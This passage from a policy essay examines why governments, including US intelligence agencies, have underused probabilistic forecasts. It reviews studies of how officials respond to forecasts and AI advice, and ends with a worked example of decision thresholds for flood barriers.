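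The averaged forecasts did much better than a typical individual, and the gain was largest at 25 years. AI makes it easy to collect more forecasts, but runs of one model share its training and are likely to make some of the same mistakes. No language model has existed long enough to have a 25-year record.

### What is lost if AI writes the scenarios

Supporters of foresight answer this thin record with Harford's point that the exercise matters more than the document. Suppose a Treasury official expects steady income tax from office workers while a health official plans to automate thousands of office jobs. Each plan looks sensible alone, and the two officials may notice the conflict only when they describe the same future together. The Government Office for Science seems to share this view, since much of its guidance consists of questions for teams to discuss, such as what they would need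 to measure to tell which future was arriving.

The argument is plausible but poorly tested. The drop in polarisation that Harford cites came from forecasting tournaments, in which people found out whether they had been right, and less polarised officials do not necessarily make better plans. The argument is also convenient for foresight units, because showing that their scenarios were wrong would not refute it. Supporting it would require evidence that participants later acted differently.

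The British health department's exercise suggests that officials can learn from scenarios that other people wrote. The officials started with finished scenarios, decided what each uncertainty meant for hospitals and care homes, and tested the results in interviews. If that was worthwhile, an AI system could write the first draft without much harm, as long as officials still adapted it. AI could also write more scenarios than people have time for. Six uncertainties with two outcomes each give 64 combinations, and a system could write up every plausible one, then produce a version for each department.

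Ministers would lose more if AI also chose the uncertainties. That choice decides which futures the government will consider, and in Britain it came out of workshops and an argument among experts. Officials who receive a finished list are less likely to notice what is missing from it. When the scenarios are about AI, the companies that build these systems also have a financial interest in how ministers imagine the technology's future. Harford finds the prospect of accurate forecasts from such companies "not wholly reassuring", since people often make predictions to shape events.

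No government appears to have published a trial comparing AI-written scenarios with traditional ones. Such a trial would be fairly easy to run. It would randomly assign policy teams to write their own scenarios in a workshop, adapt an AI draft, or only read one. Each team would then revise a real plan and, months later, face the same simulated crisis. Judges who did not know which method each team had used could compare the plans and how well the teams coped.

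## Why intelligence agencies did not use accurate forecasts

Foresight units are hard to defend partly because they have no record of accuracy. The prediction market on the US intelligence agencies' classified network had one, and in a direct comparison it was more accurate than the agencies' own reports. But analysts hardly used it, and it closed. If officials ignored forecasts from their colleagues, they may also ignore forecasts from AI, so it matters why the market failed.

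### No office would own the market

IARPA pays for research, so another office had to take over the market once it worked. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, did so but later handed it back, according to Samotin and colleagues. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was not their agency's job, and the funding ran out in 2020.

One interviewee estimated that analysts cited the market in 10 to 20 finished reports over its whole life. People entered about 190,000 forecasts, so that is at best one citation for every 9,500 forecasts. This is one person's recollection, but even ten times as many citations would be only about 20 a year across all the agencies. The ACE tournament had even less effect on reports. Agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training module to analysts, but no interviewee knew of any attempt to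 use forecasts from prediction polls in a finished report.

*A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), written for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, lists 14 forecasting programmes that American government agencies started between 1994 and 2021. By 2022 only two were still running, the CIA's Political Instability Task Force and a new public platform called INFER. Many of the others were research projects that were never meant to be permanent. But one, a Pentagon market in geopolitical events, closed in 2003, the year it began, because of controversy over betting on national security.

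Ciocca and colleagues give three reasons why programmes stalled. Some advanced the science without a particular user in mind. Forecasting is harder to show off than a stealth aircraft. And projects often fall into what defence officials call the "valley of death", where a tool is too mature for research funders but not mature enough for the offices that would use it.

RAND has since closed INFER too, which the University of Maryland had run for the National Intelligence Council. RAND became a partner in February 2024 and relaunched the platform that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND, 2024). In May 2025 it still aimed to make the initiative the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). The archive holds 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people, slightly more forecasts than the classified market collected.

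Ciocca and colleagues had asked officials how likely the government was to adopt a crowd-forecasting platform within five to ten years. The average answer was 74%. That period runs until about 2032, so the government may still adopt one, but the closure of INFER's successor makes this less likely.

### What 25 insiders blamed

Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence analysis, ranging from a regional analyst to a national security adviser. Half had worked in government for at least 12 years. The researchers started with five possible explanations for the market's failure, drawn from earlier research on technology, risk and bureaucracy, and recorded which ones fitted each person's answers. An answer could fit several explanations, and fitted 1.8 on average.

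| Explanation | Interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 (60%) | Using forecasts did nothing for an analyst's career, and no office was responsible for them |
| Decision makers' lack of interest | 14 (56%) | Probabilities did not help with decisions, and the market had no senior champion |
| Doubts about accuracy | 12 (48%) | Few people knew how well the market had done |
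| Ease of use | 2 (8%) | Busy analysts had no time to try it |
| Lack of transparency | 2 (8%) | People distrusted an unfamiliar method |

The counts for the top three explanations differ by at most three people, so their order means little. The gap between them and the other two is much too wide to be due to chance.

The researchers' main question was how best to turn a new forecasting project into a permanent programme, and they inferred the obstacles from the answers. A comment that the market needed a powerful sponsor could therefore count as evidence that decision makers lacked interest. The 56% does not mean that over half the interviewees thought probabilities were useless to policymakers.

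"Bureaucratic politics" covered two problems, ownership and careers. On ownership, one interviewee said that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible", and another thought agencies would use the market only if the law required it. On careers, one pointed out that the market counted analysts' views equally whatever their rank, which threatened people who had risen through their reputation as experts. Another suspected that mid-level officials feared a record of their mistakes. A third thought the agencies would look for other sources only after a disaster like 9/11.

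Those who complained of a lack of interest often blamed the forecasts. One said the designers had made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful" because they chose questions with measurable answers. Another thought major decisions rarely depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. A third said readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, which neither the market nor ACE had supplied systematically.

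Most of this group still thought one senior sponsor could solve the problem. If a powerful reader asked to see the crowd's forecast in every report, analysts would have a reason to include it. One interviewee wanted some forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, expecting other offices to copy anything that influential. Another thought a few stories about forecasts changing a senior official's decision would persuade analysts more than any rigorous study of accuracy.

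The doubts about accuracy sometimes came from ignorance. One analyst had assumed that the traders were bored colleagues without "an actual job". Samotin and colleagues treat these doubts as a failure to appreciate a good tool. But some of the doubters may have had good reason, because in the comparison with intelligence reports the market did slightly worse than a forecaster who gave every event the base rate.

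### How far to trust the interviews

The researchers found most of their interviewees through earlier forecasting projects and academic contacts, and some interviewees suggested colleagues. All the interviewees knew about the platforms, so they may not be typical of intelligence officers. Samotin and colleagues acknowledge this but say it is unclear how it would bias the results. One likely bias is that people who had worked on the market would rather blame the bureaucracy than the market itself.

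The researchers also warn that they recorded perceptions, which may be wrong about causes, and that their five ready-made explanations could have left out others. They point out that few people used the market enough to form strong views on its ease of use or transparency, so the low figures for these do not show that it was easy to use or understand.

Ciocca and colleagues also conducted 25 interviews, but these are not independent confirmation. Horowitz worked on both studies, and the two publications contain nearly identical remarks about including allies, so at least some of the interviews were probably the same.

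### A trial at the State Department

Most of the interviewees' complaints do not apply to an office that wants a forecast, chooses the question and can move money in response. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, arranged a trial of this kind with Good Judgment and the State Department's counternarcotics bureau, which it describes in *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017).

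In May 2015 Colombia suspended the aerial spraying of coca, the crop used to make cocaine, saying that the herbicide might cause cancer. The bureau preferred spraying to manual eradication, but it had to decide how much to spend on manual methods and how much to hold back in case spraying resumed. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether Colombia would allow spraying again before President Juan Manuel Santos left office in August 2018. They kept updating their forecasts and explained the reasons behind them.

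The forecasters agreed with the bureau that spraying was unlikely to resume. Richard Glenn, who directed the bureau's programmes in the region, said that the forecasts were useful but had a limited effect because they confirmed the bureau's existing view. If the forecasters had said that spraying was likely to resume, he said, the bureau would probably have spent less on manual eradication or chosen shorter programmes.

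This is a hypothetical answer from one official in a trial that supporters of forecasting ran. But it shows a problem with judging forecasts by how many decisions they change, because officials are right to leave a plan alone when a forecast supports it. It would be fairer to look only at what officials did when a forecast contradicted their plan.

Even this well-placed office struggled to use probabilities to make decisions. Nobody could say reliably how much each option would reduce drug production, and some of the consequences were political, such as awkward questions from Congress about unused money. The office also lacked its own planning staff to identify questions worth asking. CNAS recommends giving forecasting tools to the offices that make operational decisions, as well as to central planning staffs.

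### The case against in-house platforms

Some supporters of forecasting think the platforms themselves are the problem. One is mwstory, a Good Judgment Project veteran who now works with the Swift Centre, a forecasting group. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, he calls the emphasis on bureaucracy and ignorance as explanations self-serving. Even when a leader is enthusiastic about setting up an internal platform, he nearly always advises against it.

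He mainly argues that a forecasting tournament is a game and needs willing players. Players want clear, fair questions, such as whether North Korea will test a missile with a certain range by a certain date, but the leader wants to know how worried to be about North Korea, or what to do about it. To keep the players, the organisers gradually shift to questions that matter less to the leader. The platform also produces forecasts only for questions somebody thinks to ask, so it cannot warn of a danger nobody has noticed.

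He estimates the usual cost at six figures or more, including software, prizes, a project leader and the time to write good questions. Few employees enjoy forecasting, so small organisations soon run short of participants. He thinks tournaments are best for finding skilled forecasters, whom leaders can then consult in other ways. They can also help when people have strong reasons to lie, because participants lose points for false forecasts.

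He has an interest in this conclusion, because the Swift Centre is developing an alternative in which a panel of good forecasters studies one large topic and explains its reasoning. But several of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed made the same complaint about irrelevant questions, which a senior sponsor would not have fixed.

### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

Governments can also respond in different ways to a forecast that is accurate, relevant and backed by senior leaders. From October 2021, American intelligence indicated that Russia was preparing a major attack on Ukraine, and American agencies had detailed knowledge of its plans. British officials noticed that Russian units sent to Belarus for an exercise had not gone home and that medical supplies, including blood, were moving towards the border. The two governments shared their conclusions with allies and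 made some of the intelligence public. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

The warnings correctly predicted the invasion months in advance, and several governments used that time to train and equip Ukrainian forces. Officials were wrong about the date, expecting an attack on 20 January and then on 16 February, and they underestimated how well Ukraine would resist.

France saw the same build-up and thought it was meant to pressure Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later admitted that the Americans "were right", according to The Independent's *France’s military spy chief ‘forced out after failing to predict Ukraine war’*. French intelligence had thought that an invasion would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. It was right about the cost, but Vladimir Putin invaded anyway. The head of Germany's foreign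 intelligence service also doubted that Russia would invade, and he was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began.

Zelensky's inner circle thought Putin was bluffing, but they also had another reason not to prepare openly. Public alarm was hurting Ukraine's economy, and Zelensky asked President Biden to tone down his warnings. Even someone who believed the forecast would have had to weigh that damage against the benefits of open preparation.

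A more precise probability would likely not have settled these disagreements. France's doubts were about how Putin weighed the drawbacks of invading, and Zelensky had to consider what a public warning would do to Ukraine. Few intelligence services keep a scored record of their past forecasts, but such records might have helped more by showing how far to trust the Americans and the British, whose reputations had suffered over Iraq.

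### Which barriers AI lowers

| Barrier | Does AI lower it? |
|---|---|
| Cost of a platform | Yes. One forecast costs a few dollars |
| Analysts' lack of time | Yes. A forecast takes minutes |
| Probabilities without reasons | Mostly. Systems can write an explanation with sources |
| Questions chosen to suit players | Partly. Officials can ask their own, but systems do worse on conditional questions |
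| Doubts about accuracy | Partly. Live tests are public, but none covers questions that depend on secret reports |
| No responsible office | Partly. Agencies own their AI tools, but scoring the forecasts is a separate job |
| Fear of blame | No. It may get worse |
| Threat to experts' rank | No |
| No senior sponsor | At the CIA, for now |

Readers complained that they could not see the reasoning behind a number. Written explanations address this, but they may not be enough to make officials use the forecasts. RAND's forecasters wrote 183,752 rationales, about nine for every ten forecasts, and the platform still closed. An AI forecaster's explanation can also mislead, because the final probability often combines several runs and an explanation taken from one run does not fully account for it. Pfaff warns that AI assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.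 Good explanations could therefore lead officials to use forecasts more without helping them spot bad ones.

AI helps more with the problem of irrelevant questions, because it can forecast dull topics without prizes or a loss of interest. An official could ask how worried to be about North Korea, and the system could turn that into dozens of precise questions about missile tests, troop movements and trade. It could then repeat the forecasts every night and flag sharp changes. This would partly answer mwstory's objection that questions come too late, though a danger that none of the questions covered would still go unnoticed.

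Ownership is less of a problem for AI than it was for the prediction market, which served all the agencies but had no single owner. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Defense One, and its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years, Semafor reports. But these tools are mostly drafting and editing aids, and an agency could give them to every analyst without making anyone responsible for producing probabilities and checking them against events.

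AI may make analysts more afraid of blame. If a machine gives a coup a 20% chance, an analyst writes that it is likely, and no coup happens, anyone reviewing the report can see that the analyst overruled a better forecast. Analysts have reason to expect such reviews after the CIA retractions of February 2026. Inaccuracy was not the stated reason for those retractions, but a cautious analyst might still prefer to leave less evidence of a mistake. Copying the machine's figure would often be safest. Reports would then include forecasts, but readers would lose the analyst's independent view.

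The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, resembles the champion the interviewees wanted. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes him as saying of new technology: "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive." But he is promoting AI in general, and a director can do that without asking for any scored forecasts. His successor may have other priorities.

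### Will this time be different?

Some writers expect AI to succeed where the market failed. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, a 2026 student policy memo by Bokhari, argues that analysts forecast badly because they spend most of their time explaining the present, and that they could concentrate on forecasting if language models did much of that work. The evidence for this is weak. Canada's analysts forecast well without such help, and only one of the 25 American interviewees clearly complained of a lack of time.

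A stronger argument is that officials may no longer need the agencies' cooperation. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* notes that decision makers can already get AI-generated insights on demand, and *Software-Defined Intelligence*, by the former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier, warns that the agencies could become obsolete if they do not change. A minister who can question an AI forecaster directly does not have to wait for an analyst to risk their career by citing a forecast. Agencies might then start using forecasts to keep their readers. Direct access avoids the problems of ownership, rank and blame inside the agencies, but it works only if ministers want probabilities, which many of the interviewees doubted.

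Samotin and colleagues expected AI tools to face many of the obstacles that had stopped the market. They published in October 2022, before most officials had used a chatbot, and the tools they had studied could not answer follow-up questions. But their warning still fits what happens inside agencies. The Federation of American Scientists also blames internal politics for much of the earlier failure, and advises agencies to use crowd forecasts to supplement traditional analysis, not replace it.

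In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital systems that reward speed and easy reading can gradually make it harder for analysts to reach a deeper understanding. If so, agencies might adopt AI forecasts quickly and still end up with worse judgement.

Judging by the interviews, AI mostly removes obstacles that few people mentioned. It also removes part of the second most common obstacle, because some officials lost interest in forecasts that came without reasons or answered the wrong questions. The interviews don't show how large that part is, because the researchers counted these complaints together with the lack of a sponsor. AI doesn't remove the problems of careers and responsibility, but agencies could address them with rules.

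Sixty percent of the interviewees supported a rule requiring analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. The market could supply forecasts only for questions its traders had answered, but an AI forecaster could supply one for almost any judgement with a defined outcome and a deadline. Opponents feared that analysts would follow the rule only as a formality or come to resent it. To reduce that risk, an agency could have analysts record their own probability before they see the AI's, and have one office publish each year how often the two differed and which was more accurate.

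## How officials respond when given forecasts or AI advice

The officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed could only say why they thought the agencies had ignored forecasts. In an experiment, researchers can give officials a forecast or some evidence and see what changes. They usually measure beliefs or choices in hypothetical cases, but researchers who studied a group of Brazilian mayors also checked, more than a year later, what the mayors' governments were doing.

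### Professionals who kept their own answers

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) compared 70 American national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, with 301 members of the public. Everyone guessed a man's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, a North American or EU government imposing sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and Britain formally starting its exit from the European Union before July 2017.

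Participants then saw some advice and could change their answers. The advice on the three events came from an online forecasting tournament. The researchers told some participants that it came from people and others that it came from an algorithm, but the numbers were the same. They measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

An official who first estimates 40%, receives advice of 20% and settles on 35% has moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.25. The average weight in such experiments is about 0.3. The professionals gave advice less weight than that, whether it came from people or an algorithm. The public gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to people's.

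So the professionals were discounting advice in general, not only advice from machines. Another of the paper's experiments suggests why. In it, 403 members of the public chose which estimate would decide their bonus. When choosing between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. People seem to trust their own judgement more than other people's, and professionals have more reason than most to think theirs is good.

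The professionals forecast less accurately than the public when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and about as accurately when it was labeled as coming from a human. But this result depends on three events, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. It gave sanctions a 12% chance, and they were imposed two days before the deadline. Someone who copied the advice on all three events would have had a Brier score of about 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The experiment is good evidence that professionals resist advice, but only weak evidence that resisting it makes them less accurate. The professionals also knew nothing about the algorithm's record, so they had little reason to defer to it.

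### How sure officials are of themselves

Discounting advice makes sense for people whose own judgement is reliable. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) tested the judgement of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who were studying at four military colleges. Each person estimated how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true. Most of the statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

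Statements that the officials thought 90% likely were true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so the typical official would have done better by answering 50% to every question. They gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out this advantage. About 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less sure of every answer.

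Officials' overconfidence could make good advice look bad. Suppose an official is 90% sure of something and an AI forecaster puts the probability at 60%. The forecast looks badly wrong to the official, but officials in the survey who felt 90% sure were right about 60% of the time.

The officials also tended to overestimate the likelihood of whichever statement Friedman gave them. He asked some of them how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind the total averaged 110%. A minister who asks whether a policy will succeed may therefore get a more hopeful answer than one who asks whether it will fail.

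Before they started, Friedman gave a random subset of the officials a short text explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a chart of their errors. Reading it took two minutes on average. Those who read it scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better), and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. That is a large improvement for two minutes of reading, but these officials still did worse than someone who always said 50%. Friedman could survey each person only once, so he couldn't measure how long the effect lasted, and it may have worn off within days.

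The survey measured quick impressions. Canada's intelligence analysts, who wrote their forecasts carefully and had to defend them to managers, were underconfident. Friedman advises officials to treat their own 90% estimates as closer to 60%, and to adjust other people's advice in the same way. Adjusting a well-calibrated AI forecaster's advice this way would be a mistake. On events to which it gives 90%, lowering the figure to 60% would double an official's expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.18 (lower is better).

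### Numbers instead of words

Some agencies object to numerical probabilities on principle. In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. A common worry is that a percentage makes a guess look scientific and so encourages decision makers to take risks.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested how 407 officials at two military colleges, most of them American officers, responded to probabilities given in words or as percentages. At the National War College, 208 people read about three imaginary proposals, for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Some read every probability in words and others read percentages. In one version of the rescue, analysts thought it "likely", or 65% likely, that the hostages were in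 a certain compound in Syria. If they were, special forces were "very likely", or 80% likely, to get them out alive.

The officials rated their support for each proposal from 1 to 7. Percentages lowered average support by 0.10, which could easily be chance. In a second group of 199 officials, who read only the rescue proposal, percentages lowered support from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11. A much larger sample of the public also became more cautious.

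The researchers could not say why. One possibility is that percentages let people multiply the probabilities. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of freeing them if they are, the raid has about a 52% chance of freeing them. Few readers would conclude from "likely" and "very likely" that the odds are about even. But officials may also dislike basing a decision on a number. In that case the extra caution is no improvement, because it is sometimes right to act on incomplete information.

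In both formats, the officials generally supported proposals with good odds and opposed those with poor odds. Many interviewees in the study of the classified market doubted that decision makers want probabilities, but these officials used them. The scenarios were easier than real decisions, though, because nobody had already promised the raid in public and no rival department wanted it to fail.

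In a further test, the National War College group estimated probabilities themselves on 35 questions about foreign policy. Officials who had to give percentages scored 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, because they went to the extremes more often. Other ways of turning the phrases into numbers reduced the gap to between 6% and 11%, and there was no significant difference among the more accurate half of the officials. Officials therefore seem better at reading percentages than producing them. This suits an AI forecaster, which would supply the number.

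### Evidence that changed a policy

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) measured what municipal governments did after their mayors were invited to hear research findings. They worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, which trains and advises mayors. They randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors at one of its conventions to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described the letters, showed a template and summarised trials in which the letters had increased payment. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

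Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers telephoned the municipalities. In the group that had received no invitation, 32% were using reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by about 10 percentage points, though the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 20. Most invited mayors did not attend, so being invited raised it by only about 4 points on average. The data are officials' own reports, but finance staff, who had not attended and had less reason to please the organisers, reported about the same increase as the mayors.

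The presenter in effect gave the mayors a conditional forecast of roughly how much more tax people would pay if the mayors sent the letters. The policy was cheap and uncontroversial, it raised money, and a mayor could order it without persuading a committee. Hjort and colleagues warn that more expensive or more political policies might not spread so easily. They also cannot separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of hearing about the idea, so a bare recommendation might have worked as well. If so, mayors might also have adopted a bad policy that a trusted organisation presented with the same confidence.

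In an accompanying experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores. They could then give up lottery tickets to see the result of a trial, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most then moved their estimates towards the result, and moved them further for larger trials. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

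### How far officials move

It is possible to work out how far a person ought to move. In Vivalt and Coville (2023), *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, the standard is a rule from probability theory:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = (uncertainty of old estimate)² / [(uncertainty of old estimate)² + (uncertainty of study)²]

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 4 percentage points, give or take 1, and a study finds 2 points, give or take 1. The official should move halfway towards the study's result, to 3. If the study is less precise, at give or take 2, the official should move only a fifth of the way, to 3.6. By the same logic, officials should move a long way towards an AI's forecast when the AI has a good record on similar questions, especially if they know little about the subject themselves.

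Vivalt and Coville tested 400 people recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, saw two invented study results, and then assigned probabilities again. The results were randomly set to be better or worse than the person expected.

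People revised their expectations more after better-than-expected results than after worse ones. The difference in the weight they gave the two was 0.17 in one analysis, but in a stricter analysis it was 0.08 and could have been chance. They also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise the studies were, though the evidence for this is weaker. In the researchers' simulation, a person with both faults who had seen six typical studies would expect a gain of 4.5 points, modestly above the 4.1 the rule gives, and would be too sure of it. Policymakers were no more biased than researchers, but they began with higher hopes for the programmes and more certainty, although they knew less about them.

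Hjort and colleagues looked for the same preference for good news among Brazilian officials and found none, so the preference may not be general. If it does exist in ministries, an AI adviser will have more influence when it favours a minister's policy than when it doesn't, even if its forecasts are equally accurate in both cases.

Participants gave more weight to precision when they had real money to allocate. In one part of the experiment, 308 people divided a small sum between cash payments to families, school meals and further research, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen person's allocation. Those who saw less precise results for the cash payments gave them 8.4 percentage points less of the money and gave research 5.7 points more. In a separate test, people followed the rule more closely when they saw a study's sample size instead of an equivalent statistical range. Officials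 may similarly find a count of an AI forecaster's past forecasts easier to use than a margin of error.

### Following a machine that is wrong

Officials who learn to accept advice can also accept bad advice. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 members of the public in nine countries had to identify military aircraft with help from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, much as beginners in other fields are overconfident. Those who knew more used it more sensibly.

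In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still being tested.

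| | Public, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds, without advice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier AI trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Share agreeing that AI is more accurate than people, minus share disagreeing | +26.6 points | −6.9 points |

The estimates in the third row are adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. By either measure, the cadets were misled less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues think military training and lessons about AI may explain this, but they cannot prove it. The three years between the surveys may also explain it, because many cadets would have seen chatbots make mistakes by 2025. The cadets were also in their early twenties and had not yet commanded anyone, so the result is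 weak evidence of how generals or ministers would respond.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. The 45% figure is almost certainly too high, because it counts people as following advice only if they changed their answer. Cadets who identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice must often have had the right answer already. The totals also match the number of all the easier trials with AI advice. About half of those should have had correct advice, so a figure of 45% would mean that participants rejected about nine in ten pieces of correct advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that some people kept their answers because they were confident in themselves, not because they distrusted the machine.

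Ignoring a correct machine can still be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI system. The public changed their answers about equally often whether or not the adviser was described that way. The cadets' response is more sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. A department that buys an AI adviser based on its maker's claims could also be relying on a description that has no connection with whether the advice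 is right.

### Which advice officials take

The mayors were much more receptive than the security professionals, and several differences could explain it. The mayors heard the evidence from an organisation they trusted, could ask questions, and learned about something they could do the following month. The professionals saw only a number about an event they could not influence. Uninterested mayors could also skip the session, whereas everyone in the other experiment received the advice. None of these studies tested the differences separately, so it isn't clear which matters most.

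An AI adviser could give its reasons, answer questions and forecast the effects of a particular policy, which would make it more like the mayors' session than the professionals' bare number. This would probably increase its influence whether or not its forecasts were good. Most of the mayors had no way of checking the trials, and a minister would find it just as hard to check a forecast that combines dozens of searches.

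In the aircraft experiment, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. This gives no support to the idea that people defer to advice only when they are bad at a task, and that expertise would therefore protect a department from a faulty machine.

Officials may rely too much on an AI forecaster as it becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more errors from relying too much on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a forecaster had been right about elections and border clashes for a year, officials would have little reason to check it. They might then accept its forecast of what a new policy would do, although AI systems have done worse on conditional questions like this.

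Rules can also lead officials to rely too much on AI advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation whose procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy merits will get bad results even if no individual is biased. A rule that requires analysts to explain only their disagreements with an AI forecast has some of this effect, because agreeing takes less work. An agency could reduce it by also asking analysts to explain a random sample of their agreements.

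The agency would also need to know whether its analysts can tell good advice from bad. It could find out by recording their probabilities before and after they see the AI forecast. Suppose an analyst and an AI disagree on 100 questions, and the AI turns out to be closer to the truth on 60. An analyst who moves towards the AI on 30 of those 60 and on 20 of the other 40 is following it half the time, whether or not it is right. An analyst who moves towards it on 45 of the 60 and only 10 of the 40 can often tell when the AI is right, and so adds something the AI lacks.

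## When a more accurate forecast changes the best decision

An analyst who can tell when an AI forecast is right will have better forecasts, but these help a minister only if they lead to a different decision, and often they would not. Whether they do depends on how likely the event is, what acting costs and how much loss acting prevents.

### Cost, loss and the threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C and, if the event happens, prevents a loss of L. A government that takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. A government that does nothing loses L with probability p, or p × L on average. Acting is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, which means when

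p > C / L

The ratio C / L is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting.

Suppose officials at a port can put up temporary flood barriers for £20 million and prevent £100 million of damage, so the threshold for putting them up is a 20% chance of flooding. On 10 of every 100 occasions when they consider the barriers, the port would flood without them. If officials know only this base rate, their best policy is never to put up the barriers, and the damage averages £10 million an occasion. With perfect foresight, they would put them up only on those 10 occasions, at an average cost of £2 million across all 100. Better forecasts can therefore save them at most £8 million an occasion on average.

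Forecasters A and B (not the earlier Analysts A and B) are both well calibrated. A gives a 40% chance of flooding on 20 of 100 occasions, 8 of which bring a flood, and 2.5% on the other 80, 2 of which do. Officials who follow A put up the barriers 20 times, for £400 million, and suffer £200 million in damage from the two floods that come when the barriers are down. That averages £6 million per occasion. B gives 15% on half of the occasions and 5% on the other half. Neither figure reaches the 20% threshold for putting up the barriers, so officials who follow B never do, just as if they had no forecast.

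| Forecast | Brier score | Average cost if barriers cost £20 million | Average cost if barriers cost £10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, 10% every time | 0.09 | £10 million | £10 million |
| Forecaster B | 0.0875 | £10 million | £7.5 million |
| Forecaster A | 0.0675 | £6 million | £4 million |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | £2 million | £1 million |

B has a better Brier score than the base rate but saves the port nothing. The last column shows that this result depends on the port's costs as well as on B's forecasts. If the barriers cost £10 million, the threshold falls to 10%, which lies between B's two figures, and the same forecasts save £2.5 million an occasion.

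The Brier score doesn't show this because it averages over every possible threshold. For a fixed sum at risk, if all thresholds from 0% to 100% are weighted equally, the average extra cost of following a forecaster instead of having perfect foresight is exactly half the Brier score times the sum at risk. A government with thousands of decisions whose thresholds are spread evenly across that range should therefore buy the forecasts with the best Brier score, while a port with one decision should check how the forecaster does around its own threshold of 20%. Tiwari and colleagues, who improved existing forecasts by adding a language model's, say that this is a gain in accuracy and not in the quality of decisions.

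Calibration matters more for this decision than for ranking forecasters. If A had given 15% instead of 40% on the 20 dangerous occasions, A would have separated them from the safe ones just as well, but the barriers would have stayed in storage.

### When 20% and 40% lead to different choices

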